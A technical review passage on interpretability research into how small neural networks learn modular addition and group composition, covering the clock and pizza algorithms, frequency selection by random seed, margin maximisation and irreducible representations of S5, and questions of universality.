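When a neuron's two input phases are equal, doubling the phase is the same as adding them, and adding them also works when they differ. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) considers ReLU networks in which each neuron has two independent random input phases and an output phase equal to their sum. It proves that the probability of a correct prediction approaches 1 as the number of neurons grows. Averaged over the phases, a neuron's contribution to candidate c is proportional to cos(w(a+b−c)), which is the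 clock's logit, even though the network has no attention to multiply its inputs.

The best argument for treating clock and pizza as one algorithm is the rule that a neuron's output phase equals the sum of its input phases. This rule is already part of McCracken and colleagues' definition of a simple neuron, applies to both the disc and the torus, and makes a definite prediction about the weights.

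### The published clock

The most direct evidence that clocks average points comes from the two networks that Zhong and colleagues made public. *On the geometry and topology of representations* examines a group of neurons from each, with frequency 17 in Model A and 21 in Model B, using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a cloud of points varies most. In both models, two directions accounted for more than 99 per cent of the variance, and the points filled a disc, whereas an ideal clock would have placed every point on the rim, at the angle w(a+b). By the sin²δ rule, the two phases of a typical neuron in these groups differ by no more than about 11 degrees, or less than two places on a circle of 59.

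This is strong evidence against the original account of how Model B works, but the two models still differ. Zhong and colleagues deliberately defined the pizza by the pattern in its logits, not by its circuit. Model B's correct logits hardly depend on a−b, so by that definition it is still not a pizza, whatever its neurons receive.

Its gradient symmetricity of 33 per cent is also hard to reconcile with a pure disc, which would score close to 100 per cent. One possible explanation is that gradients also capture changes that no real input produces, such as nudging an embedding in a direction that alters the attention weights, while principal component analysis covers only real inputs.

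The attention in such networks does some multiplying. An appendix to *On the geometry and topology of representations* reports that, in networks with ordinary attention, a few first-layer neurons receive a wave in a+b in addition to the two simple waves. The paper describes attention as a non-linear layer too weak to supply all the neurons with such waves. Its conclusion that the clock "does not occur naturally in practice" is therefore plausible for a complete clock, although parts of one do occur.

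### Hundreds of networks

Two published models could be unusual, so *On the geometry and topology of representations* also compares many new networks, all trained on addition modulo 59. Two of the four designs are transformers, one with constant attention and one with ordinary attention. The other two have no attention; one adds the embeddings and the other concatenates them. The main text describes 703 networks across the four designs, but the appendices give 703 for each design. The appendices are probably right, since 703 is not divisible by four.

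For each neuron, the researchers recorded the pair of inputs that produced the strongest response. A neuron with matched phases responds most when a = b. A neuron in an ideal clock would respond equally to all pairs with the same sum, so its strongest response would be no more likely to occur at a = b than at any other pair with that sum. The strongest responses lay on the line a = b in the networks that add embeddings. They were also concentrated there in both kinds of transformer, with somewhat more spread under ordinary attention. In the side-by-side networks, they were widely scattered.

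The researchers measured the distance between these distributions using maximum mean discrepancy, which is zero for identical distributions. The distance between the two kinds of transformer was 0.0237 using the peak of each neuron's response and 0.0181 using its centre. A table in the appendix gives 0.0338 and 0.0210 for what appear to be the same comparisons. All four values are small, but the difference between the distributions is statistically significant. The claim that the two designs learn the same thing therefore depends on judging that this difference does not matter.

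The table below also lists the distances for Zhong and colleagues' two metrics, using the appendix figures throughout. Distances can be compared only roughly, and only within a column.

| Designs compared | Peak response | Gradient symmetricity | Distance irrelevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant and ordinary attention | 0.034 | 0.775 | 0.208 |
| Added embeddings and constant attention | 0.097 | 1.273 | 0.753 |
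| Added embeddings and ordinary attention | 0.124 | 0.969 | 0.708 |
| Added and side-by-side embeddings | 0.289 | 1.347 | 1.249 |

The two transformers are very close in distance irrelevance but not in gradient symmetricity, although the appendix concludes that they are very close under all metrics. Their distance in gradient symmetricity is more than half of that between added and side-by-side embeddings, and the appendix's table labels it a "very strong difference". Gradient symmetricity therefore carries information about the type of attention.

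*On the geometry and topology of representations* suggests that both metrics really measure how much each neuron's phases differ. This fits the mathematics, since matched phases make the gradients equal and independent phases lead to the clock formula. The two metrics would therefore classify an ideal torus network as a clock. This may be why Sager and colleagues' side-by-side network scored so high on distance irrelevance.

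The last comparison covers networks with one, two and three layers, using 100 seeds for each model. The researchers used persistent homology to count holes in the clouds of points. It links points within a certain distance of each other, gradually increases that distance, and records which holes last. A disc has no holes, a circle has one loop, and a torus has two loops and a hollow interior. In the first layer, the side-by-side networks produced a torus and the other three designs mostly produced a disc. If the networks with ordinary attention had been ideal clocks, they would have produced a circle.

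Side-by-side networks went straight from the torus to a circle, while the other designs had a disc or a circle from the second layer onwards. The method is less reliable there because it can miss a small hole. Some logits appeared to form a disc, but every case the researchers checked by hand was a ring with a small hole.

### Differences that remain

The disc and torus remain distinct under the unification, and the difference affects how a network performs. A disc network shares the pizza's weakness with opposite pairs, which fall near the centre. A torus network doesn't have this weakness, because all points on the torus are equally far from the centre. *On the geometry and topology of representations* calls the design that keeps embeddings side by side more efficient. The clearest divergence in modular addition may therefore be between networks that add their embeddings and networks that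 keep them apart, rather than between constant and ordinary attention. Like the original contrast, this one depends more on architecture than on seed.

Architectures also differ beyond the first layer. In networks without attention, McCracken and colleagues could replace the neurons in every layer with simple waves and keep perfect accuracy. In transformers with several layers, this worked only for the first layer. Neurons in later layers also contained waves in a+b, which the researchers had to add to their fits to preserve accuracy.

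McCracken and colleagues also claim to explain the networks without circular embeddings, but their explanation is incomplete. In a network trained modulo 91, plotting two directions of the same frequency against each other gave a circle, but plotting a direction of frequency 35 against one of frequency 8 gave a looping curve. On their account, the odd shapes come from pairing the wrong directions. This may well account for some of the curves that Zhong and colleagues drew, but it cannot explain why about two thirds of Zhong and colleagues' one-layer networks failed the test for circularity. That test compared each direction separately with a pure wave, so directions of frequency 35 and 8 would both have passed. The embeddings that failed must contain directions that are not pure waves, for example because one direction mixes several frequencies. The neurons in these networks may still be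 simple. McCracken and colleagues selected networks by accuracy, not circularity, so their fits probably include some networks of this kind.

### Whether the template could have failed

Parts of the unification are true almost by definition. An approximate coset can be any stretch of neighbouring points on a circle, and any cosine is positive on such a stretch. McCracken and colleagues prove that simple neurons activate only on approximate cosets, but they acknowledge in an appendix that every sinusoidal function satisfies the theorem. The evidence for simple neurons is substantial, but describing them in terms of approximate cosets doesn't add any prediction about when a neuron will respond. In about a quarter of their runs modulo 91 or 89, they also found neurons whose frequency, after remapping, was not a whole number. These neurons do not fit earlier mathematical models of the task, yet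 they still count as activating on approximate cosets.

Their treatment of exact cosets shows the same flexibility. In an experiment with 5,000 networks modulo 66, training favoured frequencies that produce exact cosets, and McCracken and colleagues call this strong evidence for their algorithm. Across 100,000 seeds, networks trained modulo 91, which also has factors, showed no such preference, and neither did networks trained modulo 89, which is prime. They call this strong evidence that networks learn the same thing for both moduli. If they would have counted either a preference or its absence as support, these experiments did not test their hypothesis. They say openly that they first expected networks to learn the exact theorem when the modulus allowed it, and introduced approximate cosets when that expectation failed.

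*On the geometry and topology of representations* also proposes that all four designs compute the same map from the torus to the circle. In coordinates, this map takes the cosines and sines of wa and wb to those of w(a+b), using the trigonometric identities that define the clock. Any network that places its inputs on circles and answers correctly has to approximate this map, so finding it in every design is little evidence that they compute it in the same way. It is also to be expected that networks without attention produce either a torus or a projection of one. Their first-layer neurons receive weighted sums of the embeddings, and if the embeddings are circles, any such sum is a projection of the torus.

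A network with ordinary attention could have produced something other than a disc, because attention can multiply. The disc in Model B is therefore the most informative result in either paper. It greatly weakens clock and pizza as evidence for the argument from divergence, but it doesn't establish that all successful networks share an algorithm.

Later work has not settled on one description. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (June 2026) still presents clock and pizza as evidence that the task has multiple solutions, but it also cites the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem as unifying all known solutions.

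*Beyond Neural Collapse* (Tan, Gai and Zhang, 2026) describes a possible exception to the template. It reports that networks trained on addition modulo 97 arrange both their embeddings and their output weights on a circle with a single frequency. Such a network would have only one approximate coset around each answer, and no others to intersect it with. McCracken and colleagues accept that single-frequency solutions exist, but say that training rarely finds them because they give the correct answer such a small margin over the others. The two accounts may conflict less than they appear to, because Tan and colleagues describe two-dimensional circles as a regular finding of earlier studies, including those of Nanda and colleagues and Zhong and colleagues, whose networks used several circles at once.

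## How a seed selects the frequencies a network uses

Networks that add in the same way can still use different frequencies, as Nanda and colleagues' five clock networks did. This is arguably the clearest case of training with several attractors, because researchers can list the possible frequencies in advance. For an odd prime modulus p, there are (p−1)/2, because k and p−k describe the same circle. Researchers can also measure how much of each frequency the random starting weights contain and track it through training.

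### Competition within a neuron

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, traced how the seed selects frequencies in a network without an embedding layer. Each number enters as a one-hot vector, a list of p entries in which one is 1 and the rest are 0. Each neuron has one input weight per number. It adds its weights for a and b, applies ReLU, and passes the result to the p logits through p output weights. The network had 512 neurons and was trained on all 529 pairs for p = 23.

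Any list of 23 weights is the sum of a constant and 11 waves, one for each frequency, so a neuron's random starting weights contain a little of every frequency. By the end of training, the neuron's input weights follow a single wave, and its output weights follow a wave of the same frequency with twice the phase.

Three quantities describe each frequency within a neuron: its magnitude α in the input weights, its magnitude β in the output weights, and its misalignment D, the angle between the output phase and twice the input phase. While the weights are small, these quantities approximately obey

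dα/dt = 2αβ cos D

dβ/dt = α² cos D

dD/dt = −(4β + α²/β) sin D,

where t is training time in units that absorb a factor of p. (He and colleagues print a minus sign inside the last bracket, but their own equations for the two phases give a plus.)

The equations for each frequency don't involve any other frequency, so the frequencies change independently. The first two equations make a frequency grow when D is below 90 degrees and shrink when D is above 90 degrees, and the third moves D towards zero. A frequency also grows faster as its magnitudes increase, so one that is ahead early soon becomes much larger than the rest.

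The table tracks β for three frequencies in one neuron, each starting with α equal to β. The values are calculated from these equations, not taken from a trained network.

| Frequency | Starting misalignment | β at t = 0 | β at t = 0.3 | β at t = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30° | 1.00 | 1.60 | 14 |
| B | 90° | 1.00 | 1.26 | 3.3 |
| C | 150° | 1.50 | 1.37 | 2.4 |

C starts with the largest magnitude but loses because it shrinks until its phases have turned far enough. Magnitude can still outweigh alignment, since B would beat A if B started about a fifth larger.

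In the experiments, the winning frequency typically began with a fairly large magnitude and a small misalignment. The proof covers a narrower case, in which neurons square their input instead of applying ReLU and all frequencies start with the same magnitude. The frequency with the smallest misalignment then very probably wins. Squaring is a reasonable substitute for ReLU because He and colleagues could swap it into a trained network and keep perfect accuracy.

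*Probability-Signature Dynamics* derives similar equations from statistics of the training data, without assuming that waves matter. It also includes weight decay, so if even a neuron's fastest-growing frequency grows too slowly, all of the neuron's weights shrink toward zero. This happened to most neurons in its experiments. The seed therefore influences which neurons stay active as well as which frequency each one learns.

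A neuron does not always settle on a single frequency. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (Memana, 2026) proved that a lone ReLU neuron trained without weight decay has a positive probability of ending with its weights spread equally over all frequencies. Such a neuron either stops responding or responds to just one pair of numbers. One neuron cannot learn the task, so the result matters more for what theorists can prove than for how wide networks behave.

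The mechanism described by He and colleagues explains the frequency of each neuron, but not why whole networks use different sets of frequencies. Their network had 512 neurons and only 11 possible frequencies, an average of about 47 neurons per frequency, and every frequency appeared. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) likewise reports that the surviving frequencies are spread uniformly over all the candidates. Two wide networks of this kind with different seeds learn the same frequencies in different neurons, and reordering the neurons would remove most of that difference.

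### Competition between circles

In a network with trainable embeddings, all the neurons read from the same few circles, so training has to select one set for the whole network. Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024) studied this selection in *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, using networks that place the two embeddings side by side. The random initial embeddings contained all frequencies at roughly similar strength, but only three to five circles remained after training.

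Ding and colleagues took ten random starting embeddings and trained 50 networks from each, varying the other starting weights and the data. The stronger a frequency was in the starting embedding, the more often it survived, with a correlation of 0.85. They then changed the strength of one frequency by hand, and it survived almost every time when they made it much stronger than the others but rarely when they made it much weaker. This intervention is better evidence than the correlation that a frequency's starting strength affects whether it survives.

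Initial strength does not fully determine which frequencies survive, because the same embedding could lead to different survivors. Frequencies that grew faster, or shrank more slowly, in the first few steps also had better chances. A simple classifier that used both strength and early growth predicted survival with 83.8 per cent accuracy, but always predicting failure could do about as well. For p = 59 there are 29 frequencies, so if three to five survive, that prediction would be right 83 to 90 per cent of the time, unless the test used equal numbers of survivors and failures.

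These circles appear to interact, unlike the frequencies in He and colleagues' equations. Ding and colleagues reproduced each circle's growth with a linear equation that included the strengths of the other circles, some of which helped it and others hindered it. The two accounts may describe different stages of training, since He and colleagues' equations hold only while the weights are small.

If the starting weights matter this much, networks with similar starting weights should tend to use similar frequencies. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) reports on three networks trained on arithmetic modulo 97, all with seed 0. Two feed-forward networks with different activation functions shared two of their five strongest frequencies, 6 and 21. A transformer shared none with them. The paper interprets the overlap as evidence of a common algorithm. But the two feed-forward networks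 may have started with the same embeddings, and the overlap could also be chance, since two random sets of five frequencies would share at least two about 8 per cent of the time.

### How many frequencies are enough

The network is likely to confuse a wrong answer with the right one only if the two are close together on every circle. Each extra circle with a random frequency makes this less likely by some factor, while the number of wrong answers grows only in proportion to the modulus. The number of circles needed should therefore grow with the logarithm of the modulus.

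McCracken and colleagues make this precise in their Theorem 4.7. Suppose a network uses m frequencies chosen at random, and scores each candidate by adding up the clock formula's cosines, so that the correct answer scores m. For a modulus n, the correct answer leads every other by more than δm, with probability at least ρ, if

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1).

For n = 59, a margin parameter δ of 0.1 and a success probability ρ of 0.95, the numerator is 8.16 + 4.61 = 12.76 and the denominator is 3.45 − 1 = 2.45, so m must exceed 5.21. Six frequencies are therefore enough, and the correct answer then scores 6 while every other candidate scores less than 5.4. With the same δ and ρ, a modulus of 113 also requires six frequencies, and a modulus of 4,999, the largest that McCracken and colleagues trained on, requires nine. The number of frequencies in their trained networks also grew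 roughly logarithmically with the modulus.

The proof relies on approximations, and McCracken and colleagues call it a heuristic. It is also somewhat conservative. Before the last simplification, the estimated chance that five random frequencies miss the required margin for n = 59 is about 1.6 per cent, well below the 5 per cent allowed. For three frequencies, it is about 23 per cent. Particular sets of three can still work well. When Ding and colleagues removed all but three circles from a trained network, its error stayed close to zero. With two circles the error was considerable, and with one the network did not work at all.

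### Networks that use every frequency

Transformers and other networks with trainable embeddings usually learn three to seven frequencies. Networks with one hidden layer and one-hot inputs learn all of them, roughly n/2. In 2023, Andrey Gromov constructed such a solution by hand, giving each neuron one frequency and using every frequency. *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (Morwani, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) then explained why training should favour this solution.

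A network's margin is the smallest gap, across all inputs, between its score for the correct answer and its highest score for a wrong answer, when the total size of the weights is held constant. With very weak regularisation (a penalty on large weights), the networks that minimise the training objective come close to the largest possible margin. Morwani and colleagues proved that in every network with the largest margin, each neuron has a single frequency and each frequency appears in at least one neuron.

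The first half of the result holds because a neuron contributes most to the average lead when it concentrates on one frequency. Its contribution at each frequency depends on the product of three magnitudes, two from the input weights and one from the output weights. If the neuron splits a fixed total of squared weights equally between two frequencies, each product falls to 35 per cent of what a single frequency would give, and the two together reach only 71 per cent.

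The margin is the gap between the correct answer's score and that of the highest-scoring wrong answer. For p = 59, adding the cosines for all 29 frequencies gives the correct answer a score of 29 and every wrong answer −0.5. With any smaller set of frequencies, some wrong answers score higher than others, and the highest of these scores limits the margin. He and colleagues measured the effect on loss for p = 23 by dividing 128 idealised neurons among different numbers of frequencies. The average loss was 1.64 with one frequency, 0.029 with four, and practically zero with all eleven.

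Morwani and colleagues' theorem applies to networks with at least 4(p−1) neurons that square their input, and it uses an unusual measure of weight size. In a ReLU network with ordinary regularisation, each neuron's strongest frequency typically accounted for about 90 per cent of the power in its input weights, so the prediction of one frequency per neuron held only approximately.

Many networks learn only a handful of frequencies, which is puzzling if every frequency helps. McCracken and colleagues found that adding either a trainable embedding or a second hidden layer to a one-hot network sharply reduces the number of frequencies it learns. They write that they "don't know why it occurs". Their theorem shows that a few frequencies are enough, but doesn't explain why networks don't learn more.

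One candidate explanation is that stacking layers increases the regularisation penalty for extra dimensions. Tan and colleagues compare a single circle with an arrangement that spreads the possible answers as far apart as possible in p−1 dimensions. Spreading them out lowers the loss by only a bounded amount, while using a circle reduces the penalty by an amount that grows in proportion to the number of answers. The same trade-off might favour five circles over 29, but their calculation does not cover that case. The learning rule also affects how many frequencies a network uses. For p = 31, Sager and colleagues needed an average of 6.7 frequencies to recover 95 per cent of a network's test accuracy after standard training, and 9.3 after training with an alternative rule called DFC.

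### Renumbering the inputs

For a prime modulus, the addition table does not distinguish 1 from any other nonzero number. So McCracken and colleagues' remapping, which multiplies every number by the same nonzero factor and takes the remainder, changes the frequencies but leaves every sum correct. Halving every number modulo 113, for example, turns 2 into 1 and 1 into 57, and doubles every frequency. Nanda and colleagues' main network, with frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, becomes one with 28, 43, 31, 29 and 9, and every logit keeps its value under the new numbering. Renumbering the training examples and starting weights in the same way leaves the entire training run the same apart from the labels.

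Multiplying by a suitable factor turns any nonzero frequency into any other, so the difference between a circle of frequency 14 and one of frequency 28 is as arbitrary as a choice of coordinates. This difference counts against strong universality if "the same specific features" means the same values of k, but that version of the hypothesis requires networks to share something the task doesn't determine. For the argument from divergence, the difference is at most evidence that no particular frequency is a natural kind, and it has no bearing on whether the circle is one.

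The symmetry does not make all sets of frequencies equivalent. Renumbering multiplies every frequency by the same factor, so it cannot turn a network with four circles into one with five. Even the sets of three frequencies for p = 59 fall into 126 families that no renumbering connects, so seeds that lead to different families produce networks that differ in more than labeling. Some families also work better than others. By the clock formula, the best wrong answer scores 1.94 out of 3 with Model A's circles, but would score 2.92 with frequencies 1, 2 and 3.

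For composite moduli, the symmetry between individual frequencies also fails, because multiplying by a factor that shares a divisor with the modulus would merge different numbers. Modulo 66, a wave of frequency 11 has the same value at 0, 6, 12 and so on, while a circle of frequency 1 keeps all 66 numbers apart, so no renumbering turns one into the other. The task itself can therefore make some frequencies more likely to be learned, as McCracken and colleagues found with exact cosets modulo 66. They found no such preference modulo 91, although the symmetry also fails there.

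Even for a prime modulus, the frequencies a network learns can depend on how the input numbers are encoded as well as on the seed. In one-hot vectors, all frequencies are equally strong, but a researcher can instead encode each number as a shifted copy of a fixed pattern whose frequencies differ in strength. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) finds that a network trained on such inputs learns the pattern's strongest frequencies first.

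## Which representations networks learn for group composition

Modular addition is one case of a wider task called group composition. A group is a set of elements with a rule that combines any two of them into an element of the same set. The rule must be associative, one element (the identity) must change nothing, and every element must have an inverse that undoes it. The network receives two elements, a and b, and must predict their combination, ab. Chughtai and colleagues proposed a single algorithm that works for every finite group and includes the clock as a special case. The algorithm can use any of several matrix versions of a group, and networks with different seeds used different ones.

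### Permutations as matrices

Most of the detailed work concerns S5, the group of all 120 ways to rearrange five objects. Suppose five books stand in places 1 to 5, b swaps the books in places 1 and 2, and a swaps those in places 2 and 3. Doing b and then a, written ab with the earlier step on the right, moves the first book to place 3, the second to place 1 and the third to place 2. Doing a first gives a different arrangement, so ab and ba are different elements, whereas order never matters in modular addition.

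A representation assigns a matrix ρ(a) to every element a, so that multiplying matrices matches combining elements:

ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab).

An obvious representation of S5 assigns each permutation the five-by-five matrix of 0s and 1s that shuffles a list of five numbers the way the permutation shuffles the books. This representation splits into smaller parts because shuffling five numbers never changes their total. Separating out the total leaves a four-dimensional representation, called the standard representation, which is irreducible, meaning it cannot be split further.

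The algorithm relies on the trace of a matrix, the sum of its diagonal entries. In the five-by-five matrix, the diagonal has a 1 for each object that stays in place, so the trace is the number of these fixed points. The total contributes 1 to this trace, so the trace in the standard representation is the number of fixed points minus one. The character of a representation is the function that gives the trace for each group element.

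The sign representation is simpler. Any permutation can be built from swaps in many ways, but for a given permutation the number of swaps is either always even or always odd. The sign representation assigns 1 to the 60 even permutations and −1 to the 60 odd ones. Multiplying the standard matrices by the sign gives another four-dimensional representation, standard-sign. The others on the list are two five-dimensional representations, one six-dimensional one, and the trivial one, which assigns 1 to every permutation and doesn't help with the task. The squares of the dimensions in a complete list must add up to the size of the group, and here 1 + 1 + 16 + 16 + 25 + 25 + 36 = 120.

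### Scoring an answer by its trace

The proposed algorithm has three steps.

1. Convert a and b to the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. Multiply them to get ρ(ab).
3. For each candidate answer c, multiply by the matrix for the inverse of c and take the trace. This is the candidate's logit:

tr(ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹)) = tr(ρ(abc⁻¹)).

If c is correct, abc⁻¹ is the identity, and the trace has its largest possible value, the dimension of the representation. Only the second step requires the network to multiply two input-dependent quantities. The first is a table look-up, and the third needs only fixed output weights.

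In modular addition, each frequency corresponds to a two-dimensional representation that maps the number a to a rotation by the angle wa. The rotation for a+b−c has trace 2 cos(w(a+b−c)), which is twice the clock algorithm's logit.

With the standard representation of S5, the correct answer leaves all five objects fixed and scores 4. In the example with the books, a candidate that includes the first swap but not the second is off by one swap, which leaves three objects fixed, so it scores 2. A candidate that makes both swaps in the wrong order is off by a cycle of three objects and scores 1. The table lists the scores of all 120 candidates.

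| Difference from the correct answer | Candidates | Standard | Sign | Standard-sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| One swap | 10 | 2 | −1 | −2 |
| Cycle of three | 20 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two separate swaps | 15 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Cycle of four | 30 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Cycle of five | 24 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Cycle of three and a swap | 20 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

The sign representation cannot solve the task alone. If the correct answer is even, all 60 even permutations score 1, so the network can only guess among them. But the sign helps when combined with the standard representation, because it lowers the scores of the wrong answers that the standard representation ranks highest, which are one swap away from the correct answer. Adding the sign at half weight or more increases the correct answer's lead over the best wrong answer from 2 to 3.

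### Evidence from one network

The main network was feed-forward, with 128 neurons and separate embeddings for a and b. Chughtai and colleagues trained it on 40 per cent of the 14,400 pairs and tested it on the rest. Its logits had a correlation of 0.767 with the standard character, 0.509 with the sign character and zero with all the others. Characters of different irreducible representations are uncorrelated, so the squares of these correlations can be added to show that the two representations together explain 84.8 per cent of the variance in the logits. The correlations imply that the sign had about two thirds of the weight of the standard character, enough for the full lead of 3.

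The input weights were similarly concentrated, varying in only 17 of 120 possible independent directions. Sixteen of these correspond to the entries of the standard representation's matrices, and one to the single entry of the sign representation. Of the 128 neurons, 119 were used for the standard representation and seven for the sign, while two never responded.

Removing parts of the network's computation had the effects expected from the algorithm. The test loss was originally 0.0000024. Removing the standard character from the logits raised it to 7.23, above the 4.79 from giving all 120 answers equal probability, while removing the sign character raised it only to 0.0006. Replacing the logits with the best combination of the two characters cut the original loss by 70 per cent, so the 15 per cent of the variance that the characters left unexplained contributed nothing useful.

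For the sign, the neurons' method of multiplication is visible in the weights. If s and t are the signs of a and b, then

ReLU(s+t) + ReLU(−s−t) − ReLU(s−t) − ReLU(t−s) = 2st.

The first two terms are positive only when the signs agree, and the last two are positive only when they differ. Four neurons are enough for this, and many of the networks used exactly four.

The evidence for the multiplication step is less complete for the standard representation. The matrix for ab accounted for only 11.3 per cent of the variance in the standard neurons, while the separate matrices for a and b accounted for 76.7 per cent. Chughtai and colleagues could still recover the matrix for ab almost perfectly from the neurons, and removing the other components did not affect the loss. These results establish that the product is present and that the output depends on it, but not how the neurons compute it. Chughtai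 and colleagues expected the method to resemble the one for the sign representation. Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) studied the same kind of network in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and concluded that it uses a different algorithm.

### The same list, different selections

To test universality, Chughtai and colleagues trained feed-forward networks and one-layer transformers on seven groups, with four seeds for each combination of architecture and group. Two of the groups were addition modulo 113 and modulo 118. Two more consisted of the rotations and reflections of regular polygons with 59 and 61 sides. The others were S5, S6 (the 720 permutations of six objects) and A5 (the 60 even permutations of five).

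| Network | Representations, in the order learned | Logit variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward 1 | sign, standard-sign, standard, one five-dimensional | 39% |
| Feed-forward 2 | sign, standard | 85% |
| Feed-forward 3 | sign, standard, the other five-dimensional | 60% |
| Feed-forward 4 | sign, standard | 59% |
| Transformer 1 | sign, standard-sign | 63% |
| Transformer 2 | sign, standard-sign | 73% |
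| Transformer 3 | sign, standard | 59% |
| Transformer 4 | sign, standard | 59% |

All eight networks answered every held-out pair correctly. The highest average test loss among them was 0.000031, which totals less than 0.5 even over all 14,400 pairs, while a single wrong answer would add at least 0.69. The four transformers had the same design and task, but two learned the standard representation and two learned standard-sign.

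Training another 50 feed-forward networks on S5, differing only in their random seeds, gave a better estimate of how often networks learn each representation. The sign and standard representations were the most common. Standard-sign and the two five-dimensional representations appeared less often, at roughly equal rates, and no network learned the six-dimensional one. Networks most often learned two representations, but some learned more.

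The variance column shows that the characters explained between 39 and 73 per cent of the variance in the logits for the other seven S5 networks, so the main network was a favourable example. Chughtai and colleagues attribute the remainder to ReLU neurons, which can multiply matrices only approximately and leave unwanted terms behind. The loss stayed very low when they kept only the parts of the neurons' activations that the algorithm uses, which supports this explanation. In these networks, the evidence for the algorithm therefore comes more from such interventions than from how well the characters fit the logits.

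The number of representations also varied, although some of that variation may come from how they were counted. For addition modulo 113, the feed-forward networks learned between 10 and 15 frequencies and the transformers three or four. A frequency counted as learned if its character had a correlation above 0.005 with the logits, so it could count while explaining as little as 0.0025 per cent of their variance. One feed-forward network learned, in order, 7, 22, 25, 24, 36, 30, 14, 41, 44, 48 and 50. The last five are doubles of five of the first six (twice 36 is 72, which describes the same circle as 41). They may be by-products of the ReLU neurons, in which case the network selected only six frequencies. Six is still more than any of the transformers learned, which is surprising because the transformers have more parameters.

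The order in which networks learned the representations was the least consistent result across groups. On S5, networks nearly always learned the sign first. The main network learned it at around step 250 and the standard representation at around step 50,000. Small networks learned the sign early even if they never solved the task. On S6, however, one feed-forward network and one transformer did not learn the sign at all, whereas every network that Stander and colleagues trained on S5 and S6 had at least two neurons devoted to it.

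### Why S5 is a harder case than modular addition

Chughtai and colleagues took these results as evidence for weak universality, because all the networks used features and circuits from the same family. They also took them as evidence against strong universality, because the random seed influenced which ones each network learned. The main S5 network learned only two of the six useful representations, so studying it alone would not have revealed the other four.

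For modular addition with a prime modulus, such differences could be discounted because renumbering the inputs can turn any frequency into any other. The same is true of the symmetry groups of regular polygons with 59 and 61 sides. A suitable relabelling also swaps the two three-dimensional representations of A5, and an unusual relabelling of S6 swaps its standard representation with another five-dimensional one.

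In S5, no relabeling of the elements that keeps every combination correct can turn the standard representation into the standard-sign representation. The only such relabelings rename the five objects, which does not change how many objects a permutation leaves in place or whether it is even, so every character stays the same. The two representations also differ in which wrong answers come closest to the correct one. S5 is therefore stronger evidence against strong universality than the frequencies are, at least if the networks use representations in the way the algorithm describes.

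### Whether networks prefer simple representations

Strong universality might still have held if every network learned the simplest representations available. Chughtai and colleagues expected roughly this, measuring simplicity by dimension. The two smallest representations of S5 that give every permutation its own matrix have four dimensions, so the researchers expected networks to learn one or both of these and nothing larger. They were surprised that some networks learned five-dimensional representations.

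They were also surprised that networks learned the standard representation more often than standard-sign, which has the same dimension and performs better for a given total size of weights. In the table of scores, standard-sign alone gives the correct answer a lead of 3, while standard alone gives it a lead of 2. But most S5 networks learn the sign representation first, and with enough weight on sign, standard also reaches a lead of 3. This could explain why standard-sign has little advantage in practice, but not why networks learn standard more often.

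Dimension did have some influence, since networks generally learned smaller representations more often and earlier. But two feed-forward networks on A5 learned the four-dimensional representation before either of the three-dimensional ones, and another began with a five-dimensional one. Chughtai and colleagues note that dimension may be a poor measure of simplicity, because a larger representation can achieve more with the same total size of weights. On S5, for example, the five-dimensional characters give the correct answer a lead of 4, and the six-dimensional one gives it a lead of 5.

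Later theoretical work gives a reason to expect small representations first. Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Group Composition*, study networks that combine a sequence of k elements instead of two. They prove that, when the starting weights are close to zero, two-layer networks learn one representation at a time, in the order of a score. For S5 with one-hot inputs, the score of a representation with dimension n is

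1 / n^((k−1)/2).

With two elements, a four-dimensional representation scores 0.50 and a five-dimensional one 0.45, so the preference is slight. With five elements, the scores are 0.063 and 0.040, so the four-dimensional representation scores more than 50 per cent higher. Marchetti and colleagues say that this establishes a form of strong universality and explains why the order was hard to see in experiments with pairs. This universality would apply to the order of learning, and only in networks that meet their assumptions, which include polynomial activation functions and training on every possible sequence. The standard and standard-sign representations have equal scores, so the score cannot explain the preference between them.

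Other results suggest that networks tend to learn larger representations. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* proves that, in networks whose neurons square their input, each neuron learns a single irreducible representation. In experiments on S4, the permutations of four objects, more neurons learned the larger ones. The paper's explanation is that a representation with more matrix entries makes up more of the random starting weights. In S5, the six-dimensional representation makes up on average 36/120, or 30 per cent, of these weights, and the sign representation less than 1 per cent. The six-dimensional representation should therefore have been common, yet none of the 50 networks trained by Chughtai and colleagues learned it. One possible reason is that the theory keeps the length of each neuron's weights fixed, while Chughtai and colleagues used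 strong weight decay, which favours representations that reduce error most for their size.

Morwani and colleagues calculated which network would have the largest possible margin on S5, again with neurons that square their input. That network contains all six useful representations, with more neurons for the larger ones. Their theorem requires at least 1,190 neurons, and the feed-forward networks that learned only two to four representations had 128. The shortage of neurons may not explain the missing representations, because networks with 32 to 256 neurons showed no noticeable difference in which ones they learned, and the transformers, which had 512, generally learned fewer than the feed-forward networks. The type of neuron and the penalty on large weights may well matter more than width.

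### A periodic table of features

Olah and colleagues imagined a "periodic table" of visual features, but only if universality held in its strongest sense. Chughtai and colleagues hoped for such a table too, and suggested that researchers could build one for a practical task by reverse-engineering many networks trained on it. For a given group, the table is the list of irreducible representations.

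For S5, this list includes the six-dimensional representation, which no network learned. A table based only on observation would have listed five useful representations, with no sign that a sixth was possible.

The matrix entries of the complete list of irreducible representations can describe any set of input weights for S5, including random ones. Describing a network's weights in terms of representations is therefore informative only when few are needed, as in the main network, where 17 of the 120 possible directions accounted for practically all of the input weights. A table of features for language models would have to pass a similar test, with each model using only a small part of the table.

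## Rival explanations of the same group-composition networks

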